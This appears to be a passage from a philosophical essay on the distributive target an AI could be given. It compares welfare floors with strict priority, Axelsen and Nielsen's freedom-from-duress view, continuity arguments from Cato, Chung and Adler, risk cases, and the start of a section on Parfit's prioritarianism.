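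Nielsen is right that anyone who says the AI could raise Ben from 51 to 81 should be able to say what would change in his life. Often they can. The 30 points might consist of an end to his back pain, a close friendship he has been too shy to begin, and additional decades of health. Even multiplying the goods on Nielsen's list makes sense if it means having them for longer. A healthy, autonomous life of 160 years contains them for twice as long as one of 80, whether or not it is exactly twice as good.

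The example with six people also works without numbers. If each of the five would have a better life by whatever standard suits that person, then some people gain and nobody loses. Under the strong Pareto principle, such a change is always an improvement, and applying the principle doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's. Nielsen can reject the conclusion by denying either that the five really gain or that their gain matters to justice. The article's claim that above the threshold extra resources do not benefit people "in any way relevant to justice" suggests the second reply.

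A person can therefore have everything justice requires and still be able to live a better life. Designers of a welfare floor cannot simply adopt Nielsen's reply, because welfare has no upper limit on the scale used here. They would have to measure something satiable instead.

### Freedom from duress

Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, measure what people are free to achieve, not how well their lives go. A person is under duress if she faces significant pressure in a central area of life, of a kind that would impede any normal human being's ability to succeed. Central areas include health, housing, education, social relations and political freedom. Each has its own threshold, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a lack in another, so wonderful friendships do not compensate for a very poor education.

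Axelsen and Nielsen argue for this measure by comparing two imaginary societies with equal welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has enough freedom in the central areas. In Squandaria, many people lack health, education or respect, but make up the lost welfare by counting blades of grass. They think Succeedia is plainly better. A welfarist can reply that the example seems convincing only because it is hard to believe that counting grass would make up for bad health, and that if it did, the two societies would be equally good.

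In some central areas, having enough depends on what others have. If aristocrats get two votes and everyone else gets one, the commoners still have a vote, but less influence and lower standing. Axelsen and Nielsen use this point to answer another of Casal's objections, that the negative thesis covers the gap between the super-rich and people with only just enough, as well as the gap between the rich and the super-rich. They think this wider gap troubles people because, in existing societies, wealth buys political influence, status, and better health care and education. Without those effects, they see no injustice in one person having a yacht and a mansion while another has a decent flat.

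Their view also makes the dilemma about the threshold's height less severe. Their threshold is well above basic needs, but raising it restricts freedom very little because it consists of opportunities, and they rule out forcing anyone to use them. An AI could provide Ben with a school and a clinic and let him ignore both. But if it did the same for Ana and she were too dispirited to use them, her life might go no better, whereas a welfare floor would help her.

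Inequality among people who have enough may do more harm than the yacht example suggests. Deveaux cites the Whitehall studies of British civil servants, all of whom earned well above the poverty line. The first study began in 1967 and followed more than 18,000 of them. Men in the lower ranks had three times the rate of heart disease of those at the top, and lifestyle factors such as smoking and obesity accounted for only about a third of the variation in deaths from it. The researchers attributed the poorer health of lower-ranking staff to stress and a lack of control at work. Because the study was observational, other differences between the men may explain part of the gap.

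Axelsen and Nielsen can say that men whose low status damaged their health were under duress and did not have enough. But the more often they give this answer, the closer their threshold comes to equality. They anticipate the charge that their view is "an egalitarian wolf in sufficientarian sheep's clothing". A fixed welfare floor has the opposite problem. If Cleo's gains lowered a neighbour's status and took him from 60 to 52, he would still be above 50, so his loss would not count under the target either.

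Axelsen and Nielsen do not claim that gains above their threshold are worthless. They grant in a footnote that a happy society is better than an unhappy one, other things being equal, and deny only that happiness in itself is a matter of justice.

### What people are owed and what an AI does

A theory of justice can stop at the floor because it covers only what people owe one another. Once people have met those obligations, they still act out of affection, curiosity, ambition or generosity. An AI has such further reasons only if its designers provide them. If its target assigns value only to reaching the floor, the AI has no reason to do anything for Ben once he has enough, even if everyone agrees that his life could be much better.

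Declining to take a position on gains above the line doesn't solve this problem. *Why not More Equality?* distinguishes indifference towards inequalities above the threshold from agnosticism about them, and associates Shields with agnosticism. But an AI that is agnostic about helping Ben must still either help him or not, whereas a philosopher can leave the question to others.

Under the hybrid, the AI waits until Ben asks. This settles when it may act on his life, but leaves other decisions open. Suppose Ben asks for a treatment that would take him from 51 to 81, Cleo asks for one that would take her from 81 to 83, and the AI has time for only one of them. If gains above the floor are irrelevant, it has no reason to choose either person over the other. Ben also can't ask for a treatment he has never heard of, and an AI that placed no value on his gain would have no reason to look for such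 a treatment or tell him about it.

The AI could count Ben's 30-point gain in all these decisions without treating him against his will. But if the gain has value, the designers need a separate argument for letting him decide whether to accept it.

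## Why strict priority makes judgements jump

Designers can make Ben's 30 points count without giving up strict priority. The AI would first compare outcomes by how far people fall short of the floor, and would consider welfare above the floor only when the shortfalls are equal, so Ben's gain would break ties. This target satisfies strong Pareto, but tiny changes at the floor can now reverse the AI's judgements, which is the third part of the objection.

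### A reversal at the line

Suppose the AI is choosing between two plans that both leave Ana exactly at the floor of 50. One plan leaves Ben at 90 and the other leaves him at 60, so the outcomes are (50, 90) and (50, 60), with Ana's number first. Nobody is below the floor in either outcome, so the ranking depends on Ben's welfare, and (50, 90) is better.

Now suppose the plan that takes Ben to 90 would leave Ana slightly below the floor, at 50 − 1/k, where k is a positive whole number. Ana has a shortfall in (50 − 1/k, 90) and nobody has one in (50, 60), so strict priority makes (50, 60) better, however large k is. Even if k is a million and Ana would be only a millionth of a point short, Ben has to forgo 30 points. As k grows, (50 − 1/k, 90) gets arbitrarily close to (50, 90), which is better than (50, 60), but (50 − 1/k, 90) is always worse than (50, 60).

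Continuity rules this out. It requires that when one outcome is better than another, it stays better if either of them changes by a small enough amount. Formally, if x is better than y, then in any sequence of outcomes that converges to x, every outcome from some point onwards is better than y. Likewise, in any sequence that converges to y, every outcome from some point onwards is worse than x. In the example, the better outcome can stop being better after an arbitrarily small change.

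In *Eclectic distributional ethics*, Roemer (2004) argues that an attractive ethic agrees with utilitarians in some situations and with prioritarians or sufficientarians in others. Roemer also wants the ranking of societies to have no "jumps", so that two societies with almost the same welfare levels are almost equally good. A hybrid that follows one principle below a threshold and another above it fits the first requirement well, but the second limits how abruptly it can switch between them.

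### Why small errors matter

The main reason to want continuity is that nobody can measure welfare exactly. In *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory* (2025, in print 2026), Cato and Chung call continuity a robustness requirement. Without it, they argue, a simple measurement error could lead to vastly different judgements about nearly identical situations. Under strict priority, misjudging Ana's welfare by a millionth of a point can overturn a difference of 30 points for Ben, whereas even an error of a tenth of a point could not do so if the AI added up welfare.

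Any AI that has to act will sometimes switch abruptly from one option to another, because some choices have no middle option, such as whether a single hospital bed goes to Ana or Ben. Continuity allows this because it constrains only how the AI ranks outcomes. An AI that ranks outcomes by total welfare switches where the two options are almost equally good, so a small error there does little harm. Under strict priority, the AI can switch where Ben has 30 points at stake and Ana has almost nothing.

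Rough measurement also undermines the tie-break that was supposed to make Ben's gain count. In a large population, some people will probably appear to be below the floor whatever the AI does, and two plans will almost never have exactly the same estimated shortfall. The AI will therefore almost never compare plans by welfare above the floor.

The designers could tell the AI to treat shortfalls as equal if they differ by less than half a point, but this can make its preferences circular. Suppose the first plan leaves Ana with no shortfall and Ben at 60, the second leaves Ana 0.4 short and Ben at 70, and the third leaves Ana 0.8 short and Ben at 80. The AI prefers the second plan to the first and the third to the second, because in each comparison Ana's shortfalls count as equal and Ben does better. But it prefers the first to the third, because Ana's shortfalls then differ by 0.8, which is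 too much to ignore.

One might object that welfare is too ambiguous a concept for a requirement as precise as continuity. Cato and Chung reply that ambiguity is a reason to doubt that every pair of outcomes can be compared, but that it is less clear why it would count against continuity. They concede that continuity is technically harder to handle when some outcomes can't be compared, because two standard definitions of it are then no longer equivalent.

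A more serious worry is that continuity is too weak a requirement. Suppose the value of a person's life rose by 100 between 49.999 and 50, steeply but without a break. This would satisfy continuity, but for an AI whose estimates are off by three points, it would be no better than a jump. The argument from measurement therefore also supports requiring that value not change too steeply. Continuity is still the minimum requirement, because when it holds, accurate enough estimates will protect any given strict preference. Under strict priority, only perfect accuracy protects the judgement that (50, 90) is better than (50, 60).

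### Jumps, kinks and strict priority

A target can treat the floor as special in several ways, and not all of them violate continuity. It could add a bonus of 10 when a person reaches the floor. It could count each point below the floor twice. Or it could give strict priority to shortfalls and use surpluses, the amounts by which people exceed the floor, to break ties. The table shows how each would treat one person near the floor.

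| Person's welfare | Value with a bonus of 10 at the floor | Value with double weight below the floor | What strict priority compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 | shortfall 0.1, surplus 0 |
| 50 | 60 | 100 | shortfall 0, surplus 0 |
| 50.1 | 60.1 | 100.1 | shortfall 0, surplus 0.1 |

With the bonus, value jumps at the floor, so a tenth of a point of welfare that lifts someone to the floor adds 10.1 points of value. The headcount rule, which maximises the number of people at or above the floor, is an extreme case. Each person adds either 1 or nothing to the count, so a change in someone's welfare affects the total only if it moves them across the floor.

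If welfare below the floor of 50 counts double, an extra point is worth 2 just below the floor and 1 just above it. The value of a person's life still changes gradually, so a graph of it has a kink at 50 but no gap. An AI that added up these values would satisfy continuity.

Under strict priority, the shortfall and the surplus in the last column both change by small steps. The ranking jumps because surpluses count only when shortfalls are exactly equal, and even the smallest shortfall breaks the tie. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) studies rankings of this kind that violate continuity even though a continuous function turns welfare into value. The earlier version in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) also allows value itself to jump at the threshold.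 A defender of the floor therefore can't answer the objection just by showing that no one's life suddenly becomes more valuable at 50.

Giving benefits below the floor a great deal of weight is not enough to cause the jump, because for any finite weight, some shortfall is small enough for Ben's gain to outweigh it. If each point below the floor counted 1,000 times as much as a point above it, the AI would still choose (50 − 1/k, 90) over (50, 60) whenever Ana's shortfall was less than 0.03. With a weight of a million, her shortfall would have to be less than 0.00003.

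Strict priority is the limit that these rules approach. Cato and Chung quote a similar remark by the economist Marc Fleurbaey about leximin, a rule that puts the worst-off person first, then the second worst off, and so on. Fleurbaey calls leximin the only sensible ranking that continuity excludes, and adds that it is the limit of a family of continuous rankings. Designers can therefore come as close to strict priority as they like without a jump, and it is hard to see what they would gain by adopting strict priority itself.

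### Continuity or concern above the floor

A different tie-break would not help. Suppose a ranking satisfies both strict priority and continuity, and suppose (50, 90) is better than (50, 60). By continuity, (50 − 1/k, 90) is also better than (50, 60) once k is large enough, but by strict priority it is worse for every k. So (50, 90) cannot be better than (50, 60). The same argument with 90 and 60 exchanged shows that (50, 60) cannot be better than (50, 90). If the two outcomes are comparable, they are therefore equally good, and Ben's 30 points make no difference to the ranking.

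Strong Pareto makes (50, 90) better, because Ben gains and Ana loses nothing. So no ranking can satisfy strong Pareto, strict priority and continuity together. Bossert and colleagues keep strong Pareto and strict priority, and require continuity only separately among outcomes in which everyone is below the threshold and among outcomes in which nobody is. Jumps occur when a change moves someone across the threshold, as it does Ana. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that with such a ranking, small changes in society could lead to sudden large changes in policy.

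The alternative is to give up strong Pareto above the floor. In the simplest version, the AI counts each person's welfare only up to 50 and adds up the results. Both (50, 90) and (50, 60) then have a value of 100, while (50 − 1/k, 90) has a value of 100 − 1/k, which approaches 100 as k grows. This restores continuity, but raising Ben from 60 to 90 now adds no value, and neither would raising him from 60 to 1,000.

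Adler and colleagues call rankings of this type upper-limit sufficientarianism, a name they take from Shields. The general form can also give extra weight to people far below the threshold. They prove that a sufficientarian who wants continuity must accept a ranking of this type, given some further assumptions. These include that every gain below the threshold counts, that the ranking doesn't depend on who has which level of welfare, and that comparisons ignore people whom the choice does not affect.

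This last assumption extends the result to cases in which everyone is above the floor. The argument about (50, 90) and (50, 60) needs Ana to be exactly at 50, since only then can a tiny loss put her below the floor. If she is at 55 under both plans, the choice still makes no difference to her, so Ben's gain must be worth the same as when she was at 50, which is nothing. Someone could avoid this conclusion by dropping the assumption. For example, the AI could multiply Ana's surplus by Ben's whenever nobody is below the floor. This rule would be continuous, and Ben's gain would count once Ana was above 50. But the value of his gain would then depend on how far above 50 she was, even though the AI's choice didn't affect her.

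Designers who keep strict priority can therefore remove indifference only by accepting discontinuity, and vice versa. They can also end up with both. Bossert and colleagues point out that Frankfurt's headcount rule conflicts with the Pareto principle. It treats (49.9, 60) and (0, 60) as equally good because one person has enough in each, and its judgements also jump at the threshold. Designers who give up strict priority can avoid both problems, since prioritarian rankings satisfy strong Pareto and continuity.

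The trade-off also affects whether the target can be a numerical score, which an AI needs if it learns by maximising a reward. Adler and colleagues show why a ranking with strict priority and strong Pareto cannot be represented by such a score. If it could, then for each level of Ana's welfare between 49 and 50, the scores with Ben at 60 and with Ben at 90 would be the ends of an interval. These intervals could not overlap, because any improvement for Ana outweighs Ben's whole gain. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other did. But there are more levels between 49 and 50 than there are fractions, so the score cannot exist.

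An AI could still follow the rule by comparing outcomes in two steps. If its designers wanted to score each outcome with a single number, they would have to use either min(w, 50), which gives Ben's gain no weight, or a very large weight on gains below the floor, which is not strict priority.

### Continuity in welfare and in everything else

In 2017, the philosopher Hun Chung objected that sufficientarianism violates continuity. Davies (2022), in *The Prospects for ‘Prospect Utilitarianism’*, replies that the objection relies on too narrow a requirement. Davies is attracted to the idea that a slight difference "across all ethically relevant features" should not make a big difference to ethical preferences. But Chung and Roemer require continuity in welfare alone, which Davies calls welfarist continuity. Two outcomes can be very similar in welfare but differ a lot in another ethically relevant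 feature.

One of Davies's examples is that egalitarians strongly prefer an equal distribution of welfare to an unequal one with the same total. This example doesn't support Davies's point, because Roemer's condition concerns each person's welfare. The distributions (50, 50) and (10, 90) have the same total but are not close to each other.

A better example has two outcomes with identical welfare for everyone, one that people chose for themselves and one that someone imposed on them. A person who values autonomy for its own sake can prefer the chosen outcome. Defenders of the hybrid value freedom, so they are likely to find this example persuasive.

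Davies also rejects the defence that a small difference in resources can have enormous effects, as when a patient gets slightly too little medicine to survive. Davies argues that such cases don't support a threshold as a basic principle, because the threshold only marks the point at which resources produce much more of something else, such as welfare.

Cato and Chung answer by separating three requirements that are easy to confuse:

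- General continuity: a strict preference survives sufficiently small changes in welfare and in everything else that matters.
- Welfarist continuity: a strict preference survives any change that alters welfare by a sufficiently small amount, however much it alters everything else.
- Restricted welfare continuity: a strict preference survives sufficiently small changes in welfare while everything else stays the same.

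Their Proposition 1 is that general continuity and welfarism are independent, so a ranking can satisfy either without the other. For example, a rule that counts how many people have enough welfare is welfarist but jumps at the threshold, while a rule that adds up only people's autonomy has no jumps but is not welfarist.

Proposition 2 is that welfarist continuity is equivalent to general continuity and welfarism combined. To see why welfarist continuity includes welfarism, suppose a chosen life is better than an imposed life with the same welfare. Turning the imposed life into the chosen one leaves welfare unchanged, so under welfarist continuity the chosen life would still have to be better. It would then be better than itself, which is impossible. Welfarist continuity therefore implies that choice doesn't matter in addition to welfare. Davies accepts general continuity but rejects welfarist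 continuity, so Davies is rejecting welfarism.

Cato and Chung recommend restricted welfare continuity to people who value other things besides welfare. According to Proposition 3, it too is independent of welfarism. If a chosen life is better than an imposed one with equal welfare, restricted continuity requires only that the chosen life stay better when it contains very slightly less welfare. By Proposition 4, general continuity implies restricted welfare continuity, because a slight change in welfare alone is one kind of small overall change. Davies therefore cannot accept general continuity and reject the restricted version.

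This defeats Davies's reply as a defence of a strict welfare floor that also counts gains above the floor. In the example with Ana and Ben, the ranking reverses at the line even if only their welfare changes and their autonomy, rights and resources stay the same. Designers who agree with Davies that freedom matters for its own sake have a good reason to reject welfarism, but their target still violates general continuity.

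### A threshold of autonomy

Davies also considers defining the threshold by autonomy instead of welfare. On this view, which Davies takes from Shields, there are especially weighty reasons to make sure people have enough autonomy to develop and pursue their own idea of a good life.

Cato and Chung reply with an example in which a ranking first counts the people who have enough autonomy and then uses total welfare to break ties. Suppose an autonomy level of 10 is enough. An outcome where two people each have autonomy of 10 and welfare of 80 is better than one where they each have autonomy of 10 and welfare of 60. But if their autonomy in the first outcome is only 10 − 1/k, neither has enough, and that outcome is worse than the second for every k, so the jump now occurs in autonomy instead of welfare.

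Proposition 5 generalises this to headcount rules based on any mixture of welfare and other features. Suppose an index combines these features, rises smoothly with them, and determines who has enough. An outcome in which everyone is exactly at the threshold is better than one in which only one person reaches it. But if every feature of everyone in the better outcome is lowered by 1/k, nobody reaches the threshold, so that outcome becomes worse than the other, however large k is.

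Utilitarianism satisfies general continuity (Proposition 6). The totals of (50, 90) and (50, 60) differ by 30, so changing each person's welfare by less than 15 in one of these outcomes can't reverse the ranking. Chung's alternative, prospect utilitarianism, also satisfies general continuity because it ranks outcomes by total utility.

Proposition 5 concerns only headcount rules, so it does not establish Cato and Chung's conclusion that a sufficientarian "cannot avoid discontinuous ethical judgements". In a footnote, they grant that some sufficientarian theories are continuous, such as Benbaji's, which does not give absolute priority to people below the threshold. Upper-limit rules are also continuous, as Cato and other economists have proved. The proposition doesn't cover rules that give strict priority without counting heads, but the argument about Ana and Ben does, provided that gains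 above the threshold also count.

The proposition also does not apply to the view that Davies describes. On that view, autonomy above the threshold is still good for people, but the reasons to secure more of it are weaker, and "discontinuously so". The weight of a further gain drops suddenly at the threshold, which produces a kink in value rather than a jump. Suppose each unit of autonomy counts three times as much below 10 as above it. A person just short of 10 then contributes almost exactly as much as a person at 10, and a ranking by the sum of these contributions is continuous. Davies is therefore right that some sufficientarians can accept general continuity, but this defence requires a finite difference in weight, so it is not available to those who hold strict priority.

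### Satiable values without a jump

In a final reply, Davies follows Nielsen and suggests that the values relevant to justice are satiable. If so, a small difference in welfare might make more than a small difference to what justice demands, even if it made only a small difference to how good an outcome is.

Cato and Chung show with two functions that satiability does not imply a jump. Each function gives a person's autonomy when she has an amount x of resources. If 50 units are enough, the functions are:

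- α(x) = x when x is below 50, and 50 when x is 50 or more;
- β(x) = x when x is below 50, and 150 when x is 50 or more.

Autonomy is satiable under both α and β, since resources beyond 50 units add nothing to it. But it jumps only under β. Someone who goes from 49.9 to 50 units of resources gains 0.1 units of autonomy under α and 100.1 under β. Cato and Chung think Davies has confused continuity, which requires small differences in a situation to make only small differences to its evaluation, with its inverse, which requires large differences to make large ones. Value can level off without violating continuity.

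The function α has the same shape as min(w, 50), the rule that ignores Ben's gain. Satiability can therefore explain why nothing above a threshold matters, but not why someone just below it should be in a very different position from someone who has just reached it.

Nielsen also argues that some values are all or nothing. Citizenship might be an example, since someone who narrowly fails to qualify is not almost a citizen. Cato and Chung themselves say that a prior ethical theory, not continuity, settles which cases are alike. A theory based on an all-or-nothing status could therefore treat people on either side of a line very differently without violating continuity.

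This answer doesn't work for a welfare floor, because a life at 49.999 is by definition almost exactly as good as a life at 50. Basing the floor on an all-or-nothing status would not remove the practical problem. The AI would still have to infer who had that status from evidence that comes in degrees, such as medical readings or test scores, so a tiny error in the evidence could still change what it did.

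## Strict priority under risk and limited resources

A single point of welfare was enough to bring Ana to the floor, but some people can never reach it. Suppose a patient with an incurable illness is at 20, and the AI can raise her to 20.1 with resources that would otherwise take a million people from 51 to 60. Strict priority also covers bringing people as close to the floor as possible, so the AI must help the patient. If it can then raise her by another tenth of a point with the same amount of resources, it must do that too. The headcount rule avoids this result only by giving the AI no reason to help her, since no treatment would add her to the number of people who have enough.

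Robert Huseby accepts this problem of waste as a drawback of giving people below the threshold absolute priority. His reason, which Knight quotes, is that if benefits to better-off people had any weight, enough "minor disappointments" could outweigh one person's "excruciating and lasting pain". But the patient gains almost nothing, while each of the million others gains nine points. Someone can refuse to let disappointments outweigh agony and still think the AI should help the million.

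### Four kinds of excess

Knight argues that strict priority demands more than distributive justice allows, and gives four cases in which the threshold is 100.

| What strict priority overrides | Outcome it rejects | Outcome it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Size of benefit | one person at 200, one at 99 | both at 100 |
| Number of beneficiaries | ten people at 200, one at 99 | all eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | saints at 200, sinners at 99 | saints at 100, sinners at 200 |
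| Distribution above the threshold | two people at 200, one at 99 | one at 300, two at 100 |

In the first case, one person loses 100 points so that another can gain one. The result is perfectly equal, which may make it look better than it is, but Knight points out that defenders of strict priority can't appeal to equality while someone is below the threshold. Crisp gives absolute priority only to nontrivial benefits, and so could say that a single point is trivial. Knight replies that the difference between a trivial benefit and a nontrivial one may be tiny. An infinitesimal increase in the size of a benefit would then take it from having almost no weight to outweighing every benefit above the threshold.

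The second case gets worse as the group at 200 grows, because strict priority gives the same answer even when the group contains billions of people. Many philosophers doubt that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a serious harm to one. They often cite a case in which the only way to spare someone painful electric shocks is to interrupt live coverage of the World Cup final. Knight agrees that the shocks should stop, but offers another case, in which an airport can either refurbish a shabby terminal with no risk of serious injury or build a new one. The new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and pleasanter surroundings, but its construction would probably seriously injure a handful of workers. Knight thinks building it is permissible.

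Knight attributes the different reactions partly to a bias towards identifiable victims. Others may think that imposing a risk is less objectionable than leaving someone in pain. Either way, the airport case is closer to most of the choices an AI would face, in which the victims are statistical. Almost everyone accepts some risk of this kind for convenience.

The saints in the third case work hard at useful jobs. The sinners have the same abilities but lounge about, or even burn down their own houses. Knight stipulates that the saints deserve 200 and the sinners 90, yet strict priority halves what the saints get and gives the sinners more than twice what they deserve, because this lifts the sinners over the line. The case matters for the hybrid, which leaves people free to make bad choices. If Cleo gambles her way below the floor every year, the AI has to bring her back up every year at other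 people's expense. It could avoid this by stopping her from gambling, but Knight notes that preventing some bad choices would severely restrict personal liberty. Strict priority gives that loss of liberty no weight against a shortfall, so long as it leaves people above the floor.

Designers can answer the complaint that the target ignores gains above the line by adding a principle for sharing benefits fairly among people who have enough, but this does not change the outcome in the fourth case. The AI would apply the principle only when shortfalls were equal, and in this case they are not, so one person still loses 100 points while another, who started equally well off, gains 100.

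These are appeals to intuition, and a committed defender of strict priority can reject them. Knight recommends weighing sufficiency against other goals instead. Timmer (2022) replies with a view that has several thresholds and keeps a limited form of strict priority. This view mostly weighs benefits against one another, but benefits below the lowest threshold still take strict priority over benefits above the highest.

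### From minimum to maximum

All four cases are single choices. In *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, Karl Widerquist asks what happens when a society makes such choices repeatedly, and relies on three factual hypotheses:

- Society can give every healthy person enough income.
- It cannot prevent every illness, accident and crime that pushes someone below the threshold, even if it spends everything it has.
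- Spending more will still prevent some of them.

If these claims are true, a society that gives strict priority to securing the threshold for everyone can never finish. It would spend whatever people have above the threshold on harder and harder cases, until nobody had more than the guaranteed minimum.

Widerquist illustrates this with a speed limit. Lowering it by one mile per hour slightly inconveniences drivers and prevents a few deaths and serious injuries. If slower traffic makes someone poor, the government can compensate her with money, which it cannot do for someone who has died. Strict priority therefore requires the reduction, and then the next one, until the roads are completely safe, there are no cars, or slower traffic pushes more people below the threshold than it saves.

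A sufficientarian could try to avoid this problem by guaranteeing only income, not health or safety. Widerquist replies that sufficiency is about welfare, which illness can reduce as well as poverty. This reply is especially strong against the hybrid, whose floor is defined as a level of welfare. A sufficientarian could also add a second, higher threshold above which nothing matters, but that threshold would then become the maximum.

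Even a strict rule might let people keep something above the floor, because people who could keep nothing above it would probably work less, leaving fewer resources for those below. Widerquist thinks defenders of sufficiency would find people's demands for such incentives hard to accept. An AI that did most of the work itself would have little need to meet those demands.

Second, welfare above the floor protects people from falling below it. A small mishap would put someone at 50 below the line, whereas someone at 90 can lose 40 points before reaching it. An AI with a strict floor would therefore keep people some distance above it. But it would choose surplus that makes people safer, such as savings and a strong heart, over surplus they might prefer, such as a motorcycle.

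### A one-in-a-billion chance

Adler and colleagues work out how strict priority applies when the results of a choice are uncertain. In the simplest version of their rule, the AI adds up everyone's shortfall in each possible outcome, multiplies the total by the probability of that outcome, and sums the results. It selects the option with the lowest expected shortfall. It compares expected surpluses only if two options tie.

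Suppose the AI is choosing for a million people. In option A everyone is at 90, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that one person ends up at 49. In option B everyone is at 51 for certain. The expected shortfall is a billionth of a point in A and zero in B, so the AI picks B, even though nearly everyone loses 39 points, a total of about 39 million. The AI would still pick B if there were eight billion people, or if the chance were one in a trillion.

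The rule takes account of probability, since it ranks a one-in-a-billion chance of a given shortfall as better than a one-in-a-million chance. But no gain above the floor can outweigh even the smallest chance of a shortfall. Adler and colleagues present this as what distinguishes the approach from prioritarianism, not as a defect. They think the rule offers a new perspective on social risk because of its emphasis on avoiding insufficiency, however improbable.

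Their results also show that the rule fits badly with ordinary expected-value reasoning. Since no single score can represent both strict priority and strong Pareto, the AI can't compare all uncertain prospects by their expected score. It can when everyone is sure to be at or below the floor, or when everyone is sure to be at or above it, but not when people could end up on either side. The headcount rule and the upper-limit rule, which ignores welfare above the floor, both restore expected-value reasoning by dropping part of strong Pareto. Both still select B, because only A carries any chance that someone will have less than enough. If designers switched to the upper-limit rule to remove the jump in the ranking, their AI would still give up 39 million points for a billionth of a point.

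A further result concerns choices in which everyone faces the same risk, so that nobody can gain at anyone else's expense. Consider three prospects:

- Good gamble: everyone is at 90, with a one-in-a-billion chance that everyone is at 49 instead.
- Safe option: everyone is at 50 for certain.
- Poor gamble: everyone is at 50, with a one-in-a-billion chance that everyone is at 49 instead.

Everyone's expected welfare is higher in the safe option than in the poor gamble, so the safe option is better. Strict priority first compares prospects by welfare up to the floor, where the two gambles are identical, so the safe option must also be better than the good gamble. But everyone's expected welfare is almost 90 in the good gamble and only 50 in the safe option. Adler and colleagues thus prove that strict priority over final outcomes conflicts with the modest principle that, when everyone faces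 the same risk, a prospect that gives everyone higher expected welfare is better.

In the good gamble everyone gains or loses together, so nobody is sacrificed for others. The strict rule therefore can't be defended here on the natural ground that it protects the worst off from such sacrifice.

Adler and colleagues also show that prioritarian rules applied to final outcomes violate the same principle, because extra weight on low welfare makes society more cautious than its members. These rules differ from a strict floor in how much caution they add. Suppose everyone faces the same gamble between welfare levels of 90 and 49, with a certain 51 as the alternative. An AI that maximized expected welfare would accept the gamble if the chance of 49 was below about 95 per cent. A prioritarian AI that measured value by the square root of welfare would accept it up to about 94 per cent. An AI with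 a strict floor would reject it however small the chance of 49.

### When there is always another precaution

A government that faced option A would probably not know how to reduce a one-in-a-billion risk, and would leave it alone. A very capable AI could nearly always find something else to try. Suppose everyone is at 90, with the same one-in-a-billion chance that one person ends up at 49, and each further precaution halves that chance but lowers everyone by one point. Ten precautions bring the chance below one in a trillion and leave everyone at 80. Strict priority then requires thirty more, which use up the rest of the surplus without reducing the risk to zero. The AI stops at the fortieth precaution, with everyone at exactly 50, only because the next one would put them all below the floor.

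Precautions also restrict liberty. The hybrid forbids the AI to act uninvited for Cleo's own good while she is above the floor, but it doesn't stop the AI from banning her car to protect pedestrians. Nearly everything people do puts somebody at slight risk, so an AI that could trace those risks would have a reason to restrict nearly everything.

When Cleo puts herself at risk by gambling, the two rules based on the floor conflict. The permission rule requires the AI to leave her alone until she drops below 50. But under strict priority for final outcomes, the chance that she will drop below 50 already outweighs any enjoyment she gets from gambling. If the permission rule prevails, the AI will sometimes let people fall below the floor when it could have prevented it, whereas the priority rule would leave people above the floor free to do only what carries no risk of taking them below it.

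### Abundance and spending caps

Strict priority requires spending resources on any reducible risk of falling below the floor, however small. Optimists may reply that a very capable AI would need few resources to keep everyone above the floor, since it might cure the rare diseases and prevent the accidents that Widerquist assumed would always be with us. If it eliminated every risk, strict priority would require nothing more, and Widerquist grants that nobody has a duty to spend resources on suffering that nobody can reduce. But greater capability may increase the number of tiny risks that can still be reduced, because a more capable AI could find ways to reduce risks that a weaker benefactor could not.

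Abundance helps with goods that can't be used to protect anyone, such as films, which can be copied without making anyone less safe. But the AI could always use more energy and computing time to look for hazards, and abundance doesn't settle whether to fly a rescue drone over a climber who doesn't want one.

Designers could instead cap what the AI spends on the floor at, say, 30 per cent of its resources. Knight mentions a similar idea from John Rawls, who suggested that society's other essential expenditures limit what it spends on health. A cap would protect the surplus but end strict priority, since the AI would then spend resources on Ben that could have helped someone at 40. The cap is also crude, because spending stops at the same point whether the next unit would rescue a thousand people from misery or remove a billionth of a risk.

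A spending cap would also fail to protect liberty, because the AI could restrict it while spending almost nothing, for example by lowering a speed limit. The designers would need a separate list of liberties that the AI may not restrict even to protect the floor. Defenders of the hybrid may well want such a list, but they would have to accept that some people will fall below the floor so that others can stay free.

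### Negligible risks and expected welfare

Ignoring very small risks is closer to what people do in ordinary life. The AI might disregard any chance below one in a million that its choice will put a given person below the floor. It would then choose option A. But small risks add up. If an AI makes a thousand decisions a year that each expose a billion people to a one-in-ten-million risk of falling below the floor, it ignores all of these risks, although together they put about 100,000 people a year below the floor.

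The AI could avoid this by applying the cut-off to each person's total risk over a lifetime. It would then guarantee each person a very high chance of reaching the floor. But a person whose risk was just above the cut-off would have absolute priority over everyone whose risk was just below it, so priority would still jump, now at a level of risk. The cut-off would also not help the patient at 20, whose shortfall is certain.

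The last reply is to judge each person's expected welfare instead of the final outcomes. In option A everyone's expected welfare is almost 90, so nobody counts as below the threshold and the AI can select A. Adler and colleagues point out that, on such a view, it doesn't matter how far below the threshold someone might fall if the probability is small enough. Even a substantial probability may not matter. If each of a million people has an independent 10 per cent chance of ending at 0 and otherwise ends at 60, everyone's expected welfare is 54. The AI would record no shortfall, even though about 100,000 people will predictably end at 0.

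The drain on the surplus still continues, because expectations change as people learn more. Suppose a million people have a welfare level of 60, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of an illness that would lower it to 40. Vaccinating everyone would lower each person's welfare by one point, far more than the expected loss of 0.00002, so the AI doesn't do it. On average, one person falls ill, and her expected welfare drops to 40. She now has absolute priority, so the AI has to cure her even if that lowers everyone else's welfare by five points.

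## Prioritarianism: more weight to the worse off at every level

Welfarists can give up the floor and still give priority to the badly off by adopting prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size counts for more the worse off its recipient is. This holds at every level, and no level brings absolute priority. An AI with a prioritarian target would give extra weight to the patient at 20 with the incurable illness, but it would not pass up helping a million people at 51 just to raise her by a tenth of a point.

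### Parfit's idea

Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997) begins with a case from Thomas Nagel. A family with two children can move to a city, where the child with a painful handicap could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the handicapped child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. Utilitarians choose the suburb, where the total is higher. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the handicapped child, and describes moving to the city as the egalitarian decision.

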